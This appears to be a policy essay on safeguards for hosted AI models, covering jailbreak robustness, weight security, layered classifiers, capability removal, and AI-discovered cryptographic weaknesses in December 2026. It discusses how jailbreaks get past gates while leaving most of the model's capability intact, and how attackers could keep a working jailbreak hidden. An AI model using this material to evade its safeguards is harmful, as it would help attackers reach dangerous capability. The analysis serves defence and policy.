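A developer of a hosted model should assume that someone who gets past the gate will have nearly all the capability found in the unguarded test, even though attackers can reach only the guarded version. With weaker models, it was reasonable to hope that a jailbreak would also make the model less capable. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured this loss across 28 jailbreaks and five benchmarks, and found that average accuracy fell by 20.4 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but by only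 7.1 for the stronger Claude Opus 4.6.

Both tests can only underestimate the danger, since better tools or a cleverer attacker may achieve more than the testers did.

### Whether secure weights are enough

Gates can work very well while the developer keeps control of the model, which is the best argument for relying on them. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* calls misuse through hosted models a relatively small problem, because a developer only has to avoid adding to what people can already get from open-weight, stolen and weakly guarded models, and the methods for doing this are largely known. According to the post, everyone will also notice that misuse is serious before it becomes catastrophic, and companies could then stop offering the models widely. It describes theft of the weights as a much larger problem.

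The invented example supports this ranking. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the weights leak and attackers get the unguarded model. The successes it adds per 100 attempts rise from eight to ten:

0.05 × 48 + 0.95 × 8 = 10

Better classifiers could cut the eight down to one, bringing the total to 3.35. But 2.4 of that would come from the possible leak, which no classifier can affect. After a certain point, a developer gains more from protecting the weights than from improving the gate. A company whose security can't keep out a determined government should give its classifiers less credit.

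The assumption that there will be a warning is less convincing. Fraud and ordinary hacking would probably be noticed before they became catastrophic, since many people commit them and most do limited damage, but a pathogen might cause a catastrophe without any earlier sign.

Adding gates helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose an input filter and an output filter each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get through both. If the same disguises get past both, 10% do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) therefore recommends several layers whose failures are unrelated. A developer can check whether failures are independent by recording which attacks get past each layer and counting the overlap, and should do so before multiplying the failure rates.

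### When a rival publishes its model

One developer's gate may do little to reduce the danger if a rival offers the same ability without one. In the invented example, suppose a rival publishes an equally capable unguarded model. Attackers can now finish in 20 days whatever the first developer does, and 50 in every 100 succeed. The first developer's guarded model adds nothing to that number, so its measured uplift falls from eight to zero. If the first developer relied on an uplift test alone, it would conclude that its gate no longer matters, even though the total danger has increased fivefold.

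The Frontier Model Forum accepts that a company's safeguards may become obsolete as others train similar models without them. It concludes that society also needs protection that doesn't depend on any AI model, such as controls on physical materials and supply chains. Google DeepMind has applied the same reasoning to its own commitments. In a passage quoted in the post on load-bearing safeguards, it recommends its mitigations to the whole industry and says that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do.

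This is a good reason to work on common rules, but not a good reason for the leading developer to drop its gate, which still delays wide access until a rival catches up. About five months passed between the release of Mythos 5 to vetted defenders in June and the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, which gave everyone similar hacking ability. The delay was useful only to the extent that defenders fixed flaws in the meantime. A gate that will last five months can be adequate if that is long enough to make the attack harder and defenders use the time to do so.

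### Whether to remove the ability

A product-layer gate leaves the dangerous capability in the weights, where a thief can get it, so some argue that only removing the capability is a lasting fix. But removal works much better for facts than for skills, and it is permanent only for the model it is applied to, since a rival can still train another with the same capability.

For a narrow body of facts that few people need, removing it from the model is better than gating it, even if the gate is good, because legitimate users lose little and the model becomes much less dangerous if stolen. The case for removal weakens as more legitimate users depend on the capability, because a developer can exempt vetted users from a classifier that wrongly blocks them but can't give them knowledge the model never learned. In cybersecurity, removal could make things worse overall, since defenders would lose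 a tool that attackers might still find in another model.

Some proposals are meant to avoid the choice. A developer could train specialised models on the outputs of a general one, so that a model for medical diagnosis, for instance, never acquires the knowledge needed for weapons. But the developer would have to build and maintain many models, and the Frontier Model Forum considers it unclear how well this would keep the missing abilities from returning. Another proposal is to teach the model false information. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this with little success, and it could mislead legitimate researchers, who would have no way of knowing which answers were wrong. A classifier that visibly sends a question to a weaker model is easier to check and correct than either approach.

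The choice of layer often depends on how long the gate must last. If a filtered replacement is on the way, the gate has to last only until the new model is ready and customers have moved to it. A developer that doesn't expect the gate to last that long should withdraw the old model or restrict it to vetted users. If no deeper fix is coming, as with most hacking skill, the developer has to judge the gate as a permanent one. The tolerable failure rate is then much lower, because attackers have years to keep trying.

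### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Most of these questions apply to a recent discovery. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the company and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics rather than the code, so users have to switch to different algorithms. The two companies say that the replacements recommended by the US government, called post-quantum standards because they were designed to withstand future quantum computers, don't share the weaknesses.

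CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* (2026) reports that neither the companies nor the US government has identified the standards affected by the discoveries, or said whether the discoveries break those standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, quotes a similar assessment from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid. Anthropic's recent papers on possible weaknesses in the post-quantum algorithms themselves concern a separate finding.

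#### Can the released models do it?

The choice of layer depends first on whether customers already have a model that could find these weaknesses. If they do, the classifiers on that model are urgent; otherwise, the most effective limit is to withhold the stronger models from the public.

Constantin understands the joint statement to mean that the models are still unreleased, but the statement doesn't settle this. The companies made the discoveries "in recent months" and are withholding the exact dates, so a model that was unreleased at the time could have gone on sale since. Fable 5.2, for example, came out in November.

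Earlier results show that the ability had been developing for some time. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reported in July that Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) described Mythos Preview as still unreleased, though Anthropic's vetted partners had been using it since April. By the end of July, the public had access to Fable 5, a newer model, behind classifiers.

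The two companies could find out by giving their released models the same mathematical problems, with safeguards off and without any hint of the solution. They would need to allow as much computing power as a government might use, because a large team of AI agents may succeed where a single attempt fails. They could then repeat the test with safeguards on. A model that failed without hints might still succeed if given the central idea, so the developers should also test that, to learn how much damage a leak of the idea could do. Neither company has published such a test, and publishing the results might help attackers.

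#### What the tests imply

The harm could be very large and partly irreversible. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses in some ways data is protected* (2026) reports that, according to the National Security Agency, America's adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. If a bank changes its encryption next year, it will protect the messages it sends from then on, but not the ones that someone has already recorded.

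The most likely attackers are intelligence agencies, which would not be deterred by the effort or expense of finding a jailbreak. An agency would need to find one only once and would have every reason to keep it secret, so the operator might never learn that its gate had failed. Having a month to fix the gate would help against a novice building a weapon, but it would help very little against an intelligence agency.

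Developers also have no practical way to remove the ability from the model. Attacking a cipher draws on the same reasoning as the rest of mathematics, so a model that couldn't do it would be much less useful to scientists and engineers. Cryptographers need the ability for defence too, because they come to trust a cipher when it survives attempts to break it. The companies use this argument against calls to restrict their research. They add that laboratories outside America are also working on AI, and that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

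The remaining option is gating, which both companies are doing. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they are strengthening safeguards on commercial and internal models so that these don't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. If a released model can find the weaknesses, a classifier that blocks this help is needed immediately, along with vetted access for cryptographers whose work it would block. If only unreleased models can find them, the developers should keep those models from general use until the most important systems have switched to other cryptography. In both cases, the security of the weights matters more than usual, because the attackers who most want this capability are also the best able to steal them.

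The lasting remedy is to move to quantum-resistant encryption, which happens outside the AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, and the most critical ones sooner. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the NSA also wants operators to build systems in which they can easily replace an algorithm, since researchers expect attacks to improve. American and British authorities had set the start of 2031 as their goal for the wider change. An organisation that takes until then would be relying on the gates for four years. Throughout that time, the gates would have to hold against foreign governments, and no other laboratory could release a model with the same ability without gates.
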